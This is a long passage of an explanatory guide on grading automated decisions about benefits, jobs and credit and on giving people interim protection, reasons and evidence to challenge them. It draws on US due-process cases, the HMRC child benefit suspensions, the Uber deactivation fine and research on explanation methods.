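A statute's exceptions can matter as much as its definitions. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excluded low-stakes and routine decisions, content moderation and technology for fraud prevention, and applied only to those "doing business" in the state. A benefits agency could have argued that its payroll matching was fraud prevention, or that an agency does not do business. The tenant's rent would still have gone unpaid, so an organisation should grade such a decision whether or not a statute covers it.

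### Mathews v. Eldridge and the cost of a check

Once a decision has been graded, someone must still decide how much checking is enough. American courts approach that question through the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing, and he argued that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled him to one beforehand.

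The U.S. Supreme Court has said that due process "calls for such procedural protections as the particular situation demands". To decide what a situation demands, a court considers three factors: what the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the money and staff the safeguard would require.

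Eldridge lost. According to the summary in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23*, the burdens of holding hearings on demand before payments stopped would have outweighed the benefits. The Court did accept that Eldridge had plausibly claimed that back payments would not make up for wrongly stopping his benefits, so it heard the case before he had used up the agency's own appeals. Justice Brennan's dissent noted that the family had meanwhile lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession.

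The Court put no numbers on its factors, but an organisation can. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that a check catches, *H* the harm of one error and *k* the cost of one check. The check pays when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *k*.

*H* is what the person stands to lose, *p* is the risk, *c* is the value of the safeguard, and *k* is the burden on the government.

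In the invented agency, 8% of proposed stops are wrong. Suppose a careful official would catch 70% of those at a cost of 40 euros a file. A wrong stop costs a household twelve weeks of payments, or 1,680 euros. Suppose it also carries a 5% chance of losing a home, a loss the agency values at 20,000 euros. That adds 1,000 euros and brings *H* to 2,680. The gain from checking one file is 0.08 × 0.7 × 2,680, or about 150 euros, well above the 40 euros the check costs. Over a year, the agency would spend 400,000 euros on checks and catch 560 of the 800 wrong stops.

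A wrong reminder letter costs its recipient perhaps 15 euros in time and annoyance. With the same error and detection rates, checking a letter prevents an average of 0.84 euros of harm. At those rates, a 40-euro check is worthwhile only if an error would do more than about 714 euros of harm.

The figure for a lost home is the least certain, because outsiders cannot price a home precisely. Leaving it out does not change the decision here, since the gain is still 94 euros. The error rate matters more. If only 2% of stops were wrong, the gain would drop below 38 euros and the check would no longer pay. The agency could estimate the error rate by having officials thoroughly investigate 200 randomly chosen proposals. If they found 16 errors, the true rate would probably lie between 5% and 13%, and the check would pay even at 5%.

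The 70% catch rate may be too high, since an official who simply approves the whole list catches nothing and the 40 euros spent on the check are wasted. A check may also cost more than the official's time. If the agency keeps paying every household during the check and cannot recover the money from those who no longer qualify, each week of delay costs it about 129 euros per file on average. The check then costs more than it saves after roughly six days, so officials should finish it before the next payment is due.

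Even when *H* is measured in euros, it has to reflect what the loss does to the person, which is the reason for asking about their ability to absorb it. If *H* were only the sum involved, a wealthy investor with 50,000 euros frozen for a month would get a more thorough check than a tenant who is missing 140 euros a week.

### A hearing when the software is nearly always right

In a 1976 article, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticized the ruling on grounds of dignity. He argued that the Court had treated a hearing as little more than a way to reach accurate decisions, and that people lose self-respect when officials decide serious matters about them without letting them take part.

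The objection shows a real gap in the cost test, and adding a sum for dignity to *H* does not fix it. The test multiplies *H* by the chance of error, so anything included in *H* counts for less as the software improves. If only one stop in 10,000 were wrong, checking a file would gain 19 cents. Yet the agency would have left the other 9,999 households unheard, and Mashaw's point applies to all of them.

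It is better to guarantee a minimum level of protection whatever the error rate. Officials can use the cost test to decide how many files to check when nobody has complained, but they should not use it to decide whether a person who stands to lose rent money can respond and have someone with the power to change the decision consider the response. This right costs less than it may appear to, because the agency holds a full review only for those who ask.

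### Small harms in large numbers

Suppose the agency sends 300,000 reminder letters a year and 8% are wrong. At 15 euros each, the 24,000 mistakes cost people 360,000 euros. Checking every letter by hand at 40 euros each would cost 12 million, so the high volume doesn't justify it. But software errors tend to share a cause. If the wrong letters go out because the software fails to recognise scanned documents, a 50,000-euro repair that removes 70% of the errors saves people 252,000 euros in the first year. The number of people affected therefore matters when deciding whether to repair the system, even when each case deserves only a light check.

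Small harms can also add up for one person. If forty employers use the same screening software, an applicant whom it ranks low may lose forty chances. Each employer sees only its own rejection, which looks minor, but together the rejections can keep someone out of work for a year. The software's supplier or a regulator could see the combined effect. An organisation can more easily catch repeated errors of its own by counting them by person as well as by decision, and moving that person's cases to a higher grade after, say, the third wrong letter.

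### Organisations that grade themselves too low

A low grade means less work for the people who assign it. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows what can result. The department receives about 300,000 requests a year to recalculate employment-insurance benefits after new information arrives about a claim. It trained a model to sort older claims by whether the benefit would rise, fall or stay the same, so that it could close the unchanged claims and assign officials to the rest.

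The department put this system at Level I, which under the rules at the time meant no expert review and no notice. It called the effects reversible and brief, and when asked why, it wrote about reducing the backlog and freeing officials for other work. It gave the same paragraph to explain why it found little effect on people's rights and dignity. It described a possible error only when it addressed economic interests, where it said that the model is right about "no change" 90% of the time and that, in the worst case, the model closes the file of someone who is owed more.

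That worst case may be common. If the 90% means that one closed file in ten should have changed, every 100,000 closures include 10,000 errors, some of them underpayments. The department added random spot checks, and an official recalculates the benefit if the claimant asks, but a claimant who does not know that software closed the file has little reason to ask. Level I may still be defensible, since most of the sums could be small, but an outsider cannot tell from the answers.

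Canada does have a check on such grades. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* has expert reviewers look for discrepancies that would point to a different impact level. However, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* concerns Levels II to IV, so a system wrongly placed at Level I never reaches a reviewer. The scoring instructions make this mistake more likely, because a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option.

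An organisation can correct for both. It can score an unknown answer as the worst plausible one, which gives staff a reason to find out. It can start decisions about housing, benefits, jobs, credit or health care at grade 3 on a four-grade scale and require a written reason for anything lower. Someone outside the department that runs the system can review a random sample of the lowest grades each year. The organisation can also publish its reasons, as Canada does. Had Canada not done so, nobody outside the department could have questioned the employment-insurance grade.

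### Grades and routes

The cost test also supports giving even the lowest grade some way to object, because people who object are more likely to have suffered an error than people picked at random. If half of those who complain about a reminder letter are right, a check that catches 70% of errors gains 5.25 euros per complaint. That is too little to pay for an official's time but more than enough for an automatic search for the missing document.

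Stopping housing benefit would be grade 2 for people with savings, because the agency can repay the money, but claimants rarely have savings, so it is grade 3. It is grade 4 for a tenant whose landlord has already started eviction proceedings. The routes below are minimums and do not remove any existing legal right of appeal.

| Grade | What an error does | Example at the agency | Checking without a complaint | Route for the affected person |
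|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slight harm, over in days, fully reversible | A reminder for a document the tenant has already sent | Automatic tests and a small random sample | One-click correction, with an official if the correction fails |
| 2 | Moderate harm, over in weeks, which money can put right | A payment ten days late to someone with savings | Automatic comparison of records; officials check doubtful cases | A short objection, which an official new to the case answers |
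| 3 | Serious harm, or harm that lasts months or is hard to undo | A stopped housing benefit | An official checks every case | Full internal review, then an independent appeal |
| 4 | Severe or irreversible harm | A stop during eviction proceedings; a referral for prosecution | Two officials check every case; outside experts review the system before launch | Immediate independent appeal, with a hearing and free help |

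## Decide whether the decision takes effect before it can be challenged

A decision to stop housing benefit is grade 3, so the tenant can ask for a full internal review and then an independent appeal, but neither covers her rent while she waits. The agency also has to decide when the stop takes effect and what interim protection to offer. Interim protection holds off a decision, or its worst effects, while the affected person challenges it.

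### Five ways to time a decision

| Arrangement | At the housing-benefit agency | What favours it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before effect | An official compares the wages with the tenant's file before approving the stop | The agency's own records would reveal the error | The official may lack a fact that only the tenant knows |
| Notice period | A letter names the employer and the month, and the stop follows two weeks later unless she answers | A short answer could settle the matter, and delay costs little | The agency also keeps paying everyone who no longer qualifies |
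| Partial or temporary measure | The agency withholds only the sum that the disputed wages would remove | Only part of the decision is in doubt, or a narrow step contains the risk | A temporary measure can drag on |
| Continued payment during an appeal | The benefit runs until a reviewer has decided | The person cannot manage without it, and later repayment would not repair the damage | Some people will object only to gain time |
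| Immediate effect with later correction | The agency stops the benefit now and repays it if the stop was wrong | Waiting is dangerous, or the error is slight and easy to put right | The affected person carries the whole cost of an error until someone corrects it |

An organisation can combine these. To choose, it should compare what it loses by delaying a correct decision with what the affected person loses if a wrong one takes effect immediately, and consider which loss can be remedied later.

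For some decisions, a legislature has already settled whether they can take effect before people can challenge them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, US agencies that compare people's records by computer must verify the results before they suspend, reduce, end or deny a federal benefit, and must let people contest the data. The law has exceptions, and agencies have interpreted its scope differently.

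### Goldberg v. Kelly

The classic argument for keeping payments going comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New Yorkers on welfare sued because officials had cut off their aid, or were about to, without a hearing. The city then adopted a fairly careful procedure in which a caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient and a supervisor had to agree to the stop. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review and send in a written statement. If that official also agreed, the aid stopped, and only then could the recipient appear before an independent hearing officer. Anyone who won there got the missing money back.

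The Court held that this hearing came too late. People on welfare have nothing else to live on, so stopping the aid first may deprive a recipient of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Having to look for food and shelter also leaves recipients less able to argue their case at the later hearing. Back pay does not fix either problem. The rules required a hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but the Court noted a concession that officials did not meet those deadlines.

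The Court instead set modest requirements. Recipients had to be able to question witnesses against them and to speak in person, because many could not write well enough to argue on paper. They could bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to supply one. The person deciding must not have taken part in the original decision. In a footnote, the Court added that a state could skip this early hearing if it kept paying benefits until the full one.

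The ruling was based on the recipients' need. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend the ruling to disability benefits, which do not depend on a person's income. Housing benefit does depend on income, so the tenant's position is closer to the New Yorkers'.

The majority conceded that the state would probably never recover money it paid to ineligible people before their hearings, and proposed limiting this cost by holding hearings sooner. Justice Black, dissenting, predicted that governments would respond by investigating every applicant exhaustively before paying anything, which would leave needy people destitute at the start of a claim instead of the end. An agency that starts paying people until their hearings should therefore monitor how long it takes to decide new claims.

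### What it costs to keep paying

The invented agency can estimate that cost. After the official's check, which catches 70% of the errors, 9,440 stops remain, of which 240 are wrong. This example assumes that half of the wrongly stopped households and 5% of the rightly stopped ones object, and that the agency never recovers half of what it pays to households that no longer qualify. Each error that goes ahead does 2,680 euros of harm, as in the cost test.

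The agency could give every household two weeks' notice and keep paying in the meantime. The 9,200 households that no longer qualify would then receive 280 euros each, a total of 2,576,000 euros, and the agency would lose half of it, 1,288,000 euros. The notice would protect the 120 households that object to having their payments wrongly stopped, preventing 321,600 euros of harm. Even that figure assumes that the agency can settle every objection within two weeks, although it now takes twelve weeks to correct an error.

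The agency could instead stop the benefit on schedule but restart it at once for anyone who objects, and keep paying during the eight-week review. Then only 460 households that no longer qualify receive extra money, 1,120 euros each. The agency loses half of that 515,200 euros, or 257,600. It protects the same 120 households and averts the same 321,600 euros of harm, which is 64,000 euros more than it loses.

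That margin is thin. If everything else stays the same, any one of these changes would wipe it out:

| Assumption | Value used | Paying objectors costs more than it saves if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly stopped households that object | 5% | above 6.2% |
| Wrongly stopped households that object | 50% | below 40% |
| Overpaid money never recovered | 50% | above 62% |
| Length of the review | 8 weeks | above 10 weeks |
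| Harm from one error | 2,680 euros | below about 2,150 euros |

The 5% is the assumption most likely to reverse the result, because the policy itself can change it. Once people learn that an objection brings eight more weeks of money, more of those who no longer qualify will object. The agency can best protect against this by reviewing objections faster. If it finished its reviews in four weeks, the arrangement would still break even with 12.5% of those who no longer qualify objecting, which supports the majority's answer to Black.

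The harm figure is also uncertain. Without the allowance for lost homes, it falls to 1,680 euros, and paying objectors costs more than the harm it prevents. But the sums are close, and a euro of rent money matters more to a household without savings than to the agency, which seems a good enough reason to pay. Neither option helps the 120 households whose payments are wrongly stopped and who never object, so the agency still needs the check before it stops payments.

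On these figures, giving everyone two weeks' notice would cost twice what it saves, even if all 240 wrongly stopped households objected. This is mainly because the official's check has already reduced the share of stops that are wrong to 2.5%. If more than about 9.5% were wrong, the notice would save more than it costs.

### Child benefit stopped over a flight record

The error rate can be far higher than that. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examines a scheme in which the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), looked for people who had moved abroad and still claimed child benefit. The Home Office compared claimants with airline records and flagged anyone who seemed to have been away for twelve weeks or more. Between August and October 2025, HMRC immediately suspended payments to 23,794 flagged claimants, then wrote to ask for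 proof of residence. By April 2026 it had accepted 59% of them as eligible and found 38% ineligible.

HMRC told the auditors that staff made each suspension and that it used no automated decision-making. But staff used a data match to select whose payments to consider stopping, and the match was unreliable because airline records include trips that people booked but never took. One flagged family had turned back because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

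In a pilot, 61% of the claimants HMRC investigated turned out to be ineligible, which it took as support for suspending payments immediately. But the other 39% were entitled to the money and had their payments cut off too. Before payments stopped in the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for a UK job, which removed 12% of the matches. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It continued to suspend payments immediately, even though that approach depended on the check it had weakened.

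The 59% is only an approximate error rate. HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some who did may not have qualified. There were also errors in the other direction, since The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal. Even so, the share of wrong suspensions was clearly many times the 9.5% at which notice would pay for itself at the housing-benefit agency. Child benefit payments are smaller, but that also makes each week of notice cheaper.

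HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check as the first step again. Claimants now have a month to answer before HMRC suspends payments. If it does suspend them, claimants have another month before it makes a final decision. An adviser quoted by The Detail thought a month was tight because HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive. An organisation can avoid that problem by counting the notice period from delivery.

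### When waiting is dangerous

Some decisions must take effect before a hearing. In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed earlier cases in which officials could act first, including the seizure of spoiled food and of mislabelled vitamins. It quoted a lower court's test, which allows this when the public faces harm and the private interest at stake is reasonably thought less important. For example, a warehouse owner can wait for compensation for seized poultry, while an outbreak of food poisoning is harder to undo.

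Fraud in progress can meet that test. If a bank's software detects a thief emptying a customer's account, two weeks' notice would give the thief time to finish. But an organisation should first ask whether the loss is still growing. A suspicion about a payment claimed last year may deserve a thorough investigation, but stopping this week's rent money will not recover that payment.

It should also take the narrowest step that contains the danger. The bank can hold one suspicious transfer and leave the customer able to buy food. If someone has redirected a tenant's benefit to a stranger's bank account, the agency can block payments to that account and pay the landlord directly. Sometimes only a broad measure will work. If a passenger reports that a driver attacked them, the company should suspend the driver at once and have a person examine the report within a day or so.

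### Uber's deactivated drivers

Uber's treatment of drivers in Europe shows how a temporary measure can count as a serious decision in its own right. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the Dutch data protection authority's finding that, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically and temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

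The case began in France, where 171 drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation that filed a collective complaint with the French data protection authority in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for taking fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and for telling drivers too little about them. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

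Uber said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying it deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber added that the authority had examined policies the company discontinued years ago, and that it now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal. The European Data Protection Board confirms that Uber has stopped the violations.

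Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fine may well be reduced or annulled. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled in court or was under challenge.

The authority did not treat a suspension as minor just because it was temporary. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next" and that a person should have looked at the decisions first. That person would also need the power and the information to overturn the software's decisions.

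The two grounds for deactivation call for different timing. Low ratings build up over many trips, so Uber could have warned a driver and had someone check the ratings before deactivating the account, with little harm to passengers. Suspected fraud is more urgent. Uber's systems checked for needless detours that inflated the fare and for trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete. Even in these cases, the company could have withheld the disputed part of a fare and let the driver keep working until someone reviewed the route.

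### Suspensions that become final

It is hard to judge whether suspensions were "usually brief" without knowing how long the longest ones lasted. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore people's payments. At the end of December 2025, two months after it stopped opening new cases, HMRC still had not finished its enquiries for 7% of the claimants it eventually accepted, or roughly 1,000 families.

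A long suspension can have the same effect as a final decision to end a benefit. Suppose the tenant's landlord can start eviction proceedings after two months of arrears. If the agency suspends her benefit "pending enquiries" and takes nine weeks over them, she may lose her home before any official has decided that she no longer qualifies. She may also have no decision to appeal. In HMRC's process, claimants could send in evidence during the suspension, but they could get a formal reconsideration only after HMRC decided to end the benefit, so a slower enquiry meant a longer wait for that right.

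The agency can prevent this by letting the tenant contest the suspension itself from the first day and by giving it an end date. That date should fall before the harm becomes hard to undo, which in her case means well before the second month's rent is due. If the agency has not decided by then, payment should resume automatically unless an official who did not order the suspension extends it and gives written reasons.

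If payments resume automatically, a slow agency will pay some people who no longer qualify. The agency bears that loss, and it can limit the loss by speeding up the enquiry. With an open-ended suspension, the loss from delay falls on the tenant, who has no way to make the enquiry go faster.

An automatic end date for a suspension would be a mistake when the danger is to other people. A driver accused of assault should not get passengers again just because the company has a backlog. The company can instead send an overdue case to a senior manager and pay the driver for lost earnings in the meantime, as employers do when they suspend staff on full pay during an investigation.

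## Give people reasons and evidence they can use to object

If the agency restarts the tenant's payments when she objects, she can pay her rent while she argues her case. She also needs information she can use to challenge the decision, and an accurate explanation may not give her any. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank's software refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. That explanation is accurate, but it doesn't let her find out whether the bank used an old record or calculated the ratio wrongly. If the bank wrote that it had counted 1,300 euros of monthly debt payments against an income of 2,500 euros, she could quickly spot a mistake.

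### Two standards for a correct decision

To object, a person has to show that the decision was wrong by some standard. Freiesleben and colleagues use the organisation's own aims as the standard, because most disputes are negotiated and never reach a court. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it has reason to listen to an applicant who can show that she will.

Suppose an invented bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 80%. The definitions separate two correct decisions from the one the bank actually makes:

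- The normatively correct decision is *y*, which is 1 (lend) if the applicant would repay and 0 (refuse) if she would not.
- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. Here *x* stands for the true facts the bank considers, such as her income and debts, *p*(*x*) is the real probability that someone with those facts repays, and *τ* is the threshold of 0.80.
- The actual decision is to lend if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is what the bank has on file.

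Suppose 76 of every 100 people who share certain facts would repay a loan. A bank that refuses all 100 is justified by the evidence it has, but it makes the wrong decision about the 76 who would repay. Each of them has a fair complaint that they can't prove from the facts the bank considers.

### Why common explanation methods fall short

Computer scientists have built tools that explain a model's output by changing the input slightly and seeing how the output changes. Many hoped people could use these tools to object to automated decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues tried three of them on models trained on 800 German loan records, and argue that each can reveal an error only somewhere near the person's case.

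A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to a person's file that would have reversed the decision. One applicant was rejected for a loan of 1,344, but the model would have approved a request for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more would help. If both applications deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the file, collects the model's estimate for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows which facts raise or lower the estimate for files similar to the original. For the same applicant, a larger loan raised the estimated chance of repayment. If larger loans are riskier, as common sense suggests, and the formula fits well enough, some of the estimates must be wrong. But a wrong estimate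 doesn't always change the decision. If the bank lends above a threshold of 0.50, an applicant whose real chance of repaying is 0.60 correctly gets the loan even if the model estimates 0.80.

Anchors are short lists of conditions that almost guarantee the same decision in similar cases, whatever their other details. In the German data, a loan term above 31 months combined with certain current-account statuses always led to refusal. An applicant might reply that people with enough savings should get such loans. If she is right, the model is wrong about some people who meet the anchor's conditions and have enough savings, though perhaps not about her. If she has the savings herself, she can use her rule to contest the refusal without the anchor.

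Since most models make errors somewhere, a bank can accept all of this and still stand by its refusal.

### Three kinds of evidence, and one loan refusal

An applicant asks a hypothetical bank for a loan of 9,000 euros. The bank's model estimates a 74% chance that she will repay, so the bank refuses. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could change the result.

The first is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the bank repeats the process 100 times and gets 100 models with about the same overall accuracy, of which 62 refuse her and 38 approve. If refusal is correct, 38 models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 62 are. So a model drawn at random from this group has at least a 38% chance of being wrong. In general,

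chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse).

This assumes that the file is accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The bound also never exceeds 50%, so it cannot show on its own that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. Freiesleben and colleagues count the bound among the grounds for reversal, but it seems a better reason to have a person make a new decision.

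An applicant has a much stronger case when the data are wrong. Suppose the file includes a 6,000-euro car loan that belongs to someone with the same name. If the bank removes the loan, reruns the model and the estimate rises to 86%, the bank should lend, because its only ground for refusing would be doubt about its own model. If the estimate rose to only 78%, the bank would still have to correct the file, but the refusal would stand. To make this argument, the applicant needs to see the data and the model's estimate after the correction.

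Finally, suppose the file is accurate and all 100 models reject the application, but the applicant has just signed a permanent contract for a better job, and the software has no field for future work. The bank finds 200 earlier borrowers with similar scores and contracts, of whom 182 (91%) repaid, which is well above the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, an extra fact doesn't cause an ideal decision-maker to make more mistakes. Real banks rarely have 200 matching cases, so an employee usually has to judge how much the contract matters.

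People can object by showing that the data is wrong, as when a tenant's file contains another woman's wages, or by pointing to an overlooked fact, such as that a mother's son lives with her half the week.

### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote are less dismissive of counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough evidence to justify a review, rather than enough to justify overturning the decision. By that standard, the applicant who needed to borrow 38 more has a good claim to a review.

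They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. In these cases, a counterfactual can be a complete objection by itself. If a job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else on his file the same, he has strong grounds to object. This is true even if one more year of experience would also have got him the interview and would have been a smaller change.

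An employer can choose a counterfactual that reveals nothing damaging, and checking them all takes work. An applicant might be rejected for being neither white nor male, even though changing only race or only sex would not change the decision. Two such characteristics give three combinations to test, and five give 31.

People also need to recognise which facts matter. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's software predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not fit him. He can make that argument only if he knows how the diet, the iron and the disorder are connected. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions,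 with a case worker to help choose them. For Aisha's mortgage, they recommend the simpler step of showing her the record and asking whether it is correct.

### What happened in 168 legal cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and records how much evidence the challengers obtained in each. A case counted as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a court order or judgment for the challenger, or a regulator's formal finding. Of the resolved cases with full or partial access to evidence, 101 of 109 succeeded, compared with 1 of 11 without access. That one success was against a California unemployment agency that had locked out large numbers of people and backed down under political pressure.

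The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with access won 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. In four cases people had a detailed explanation but no access, and they lost all four.

Stewart makes no causal claim, and the data could not support one. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases, and companies that have to hand over damaging documents tend to settle. Government agencies, which usually win, can also demand evidence that a dismissed driver cannot. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the software, and no access if their claims stayed general. This makes the problem worse, because people with specific claims would probably win more often anyway.

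Stewart was also the only coder, and on rereading 50 cases two weeks later, gave the same answer about access in 47. The tables are slightly inconsistent. One counts 13 resolved cases without access instead of 11, and a case about LinkedIn's salary estimates is a loss with access in the text but a loss without it in the case list. More seriously, according to the list, three of the losses without access, all against Uber or Lyft, were due to arbitration agreements. Better evidence would not have helped those people, because the agreements kept them out of court.

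The figures are consistent with the claim that people rarely win without evidence, but they cannot show how many of the people who lost would have won with it.

Stewart also describes five ways a challenge can fail. A person may receive no reason, or a reason she cannot check. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it. She may be able to appeal, but with no standard for what counts as winning. Or she may win and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves it on the record. Even excellent evidence removes only one of these obstacles. All six challengers who sued online platforms had full access to the algorithm but still lost, because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from many claims over what their users post.

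### Letting people rerun the decision

Stewart's main proposal is a right to test the software. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their own file to the model version that made the decision. They would see the resulting scores but not the model's workings. If the organisation had not kept that version, a reviewer would presume in the person's favour.

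In Stewart's example, a hiring system rejects Maria, who is 58, with a score of 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This does not give her the job, but it does give her grounds for an appeal, at which the employer has to justify the difference.

Freiesleben and colleagues' argument about nearby errors applies to these tests too. A person learns most from a rerun when the new entry is the true one, as with the tenant's wages, or when the change is to something the organisation may not use, such as Maria's age. If she changed "25 years" of experience to "extensive" and gained a few points, the employer could reasonably reply that the two are not equivalent. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes ought to make no difference, and leaves the decision to whoever hears the appeal.

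### A model notice for the stopped benefit

The housing-benefit agency can put the most useful evidence in its first letter. The tenant should not need 50 tests to find out that the agency wrongly recorded her as having worked in a bakery. The names, dates and amounts here are invented.

| What she needs to know | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| The decision | We are stopping your housing benefit of 140 euros a week. The first payment you will miss is the one due on 8 March. |
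| Who or what decided | A computer program compared your file with payroll records and proposed the stop. An official, J. Brandt, approved it on 1 March. |
| The facts and their source | We counted January wages of 1,900 euros from Hartmann Bakery, which the national payroll register sent us on 9 February. We also counted 1,150 euros from your job at the school, which you told us about. The limit for your household is 1,600 euros a month. |
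| What would change the result | If the bakery wages are not yours, you still qualify. You may also qualify if you earned them in January only. |
| What to send | If you have not worked for the bakery, just tell us. You do not have to prove it, and we will check with the employer. If you worked there for one month, send your payslips for December to February. If we have missed something else about your household, tell us, even if no form asks about it. |
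| By when, and what happens next | Reply by 12 April. We will restart your payments as soon as you object and decide within eight weeks. If the stop was correct, you may have to repay what you received in the meantime. |

The wording about proof matters because the tenant cannot produce a payslip for a job she never had. The agency can ask the bakery for the employee's date of birth and settle the question in a day. It should also leave the other woman's name out of the letter, since the tenant can recognise the mistake without it.

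The letter omits the model's score of 0.83 because it would take up space without giving the tenant anything to check. The agency should still give the score to anyone who asks. A bank whose decision depends more on the model could add a line such as "38 of 100 equally accurate versions of our software would have approved you", so the applicant knows a review is worth requesting.

### Notice and access in Colorado, California and the EU

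From 1 January 2027, rules in Colorado and California will require organisations to give people some of this information about covered decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states, and the table adds the EU's GDPR.

| | Colorado | California | EU (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | A clear notice that the organisation uses such software; a prominent public notice is enough | A notice when collecting the data, with the kinds of data that affect the output, the role of any human and how to opt out | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
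| After an unfavourable decision | Without a request: a plain description of the decision, the software's role and the person's rights | On request: how the software processed the person's data, the output, and how the business used it | On request: a copy of the data and an explanation of how the software used it |
| Correction | Wrong facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores | Through the state's general privacy law | Inaccurate personal data |

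Colorado's description must arrive within 30 days, as the National Law Review notes, and Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that it must come with a simple way to request more information about the software and the data it used. California gives people more detail about the output, but only if they ask. Few people probably will ask, judging by Stewart's figure of two to five access requests a year for every 1,000 people under the GDPR. A law that sent people California's more specific data automatically, as Colorado does with its description, would serve them best.

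The Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed more detailed rules in August. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an employer would break the law if it could not give the principal reasons for an unfavourable result, so it could not use a tool whose supplier was unable to provide them. Employers would also have to give details of their data sources, the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports. That second duty would help the tenant more, because she could not use a principal reason such as "household income" to object.

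Businesses object to the timing. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." People who receive a useless notice cannot sue over it themselves, because the act creates no new private right to do so, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary.

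In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much an organisation must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be sufficient. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

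That suggestion describes a counterfactual, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider weak evidence by itself. It is much more useful alongside the data on file, which a person can also request under the GDPR. They argue that the right to an explanation could extend to rerunning the model with other inputs and learning how much equally good models disagree, though the court did not go that far.

### Gaming, trade secrets and too much information

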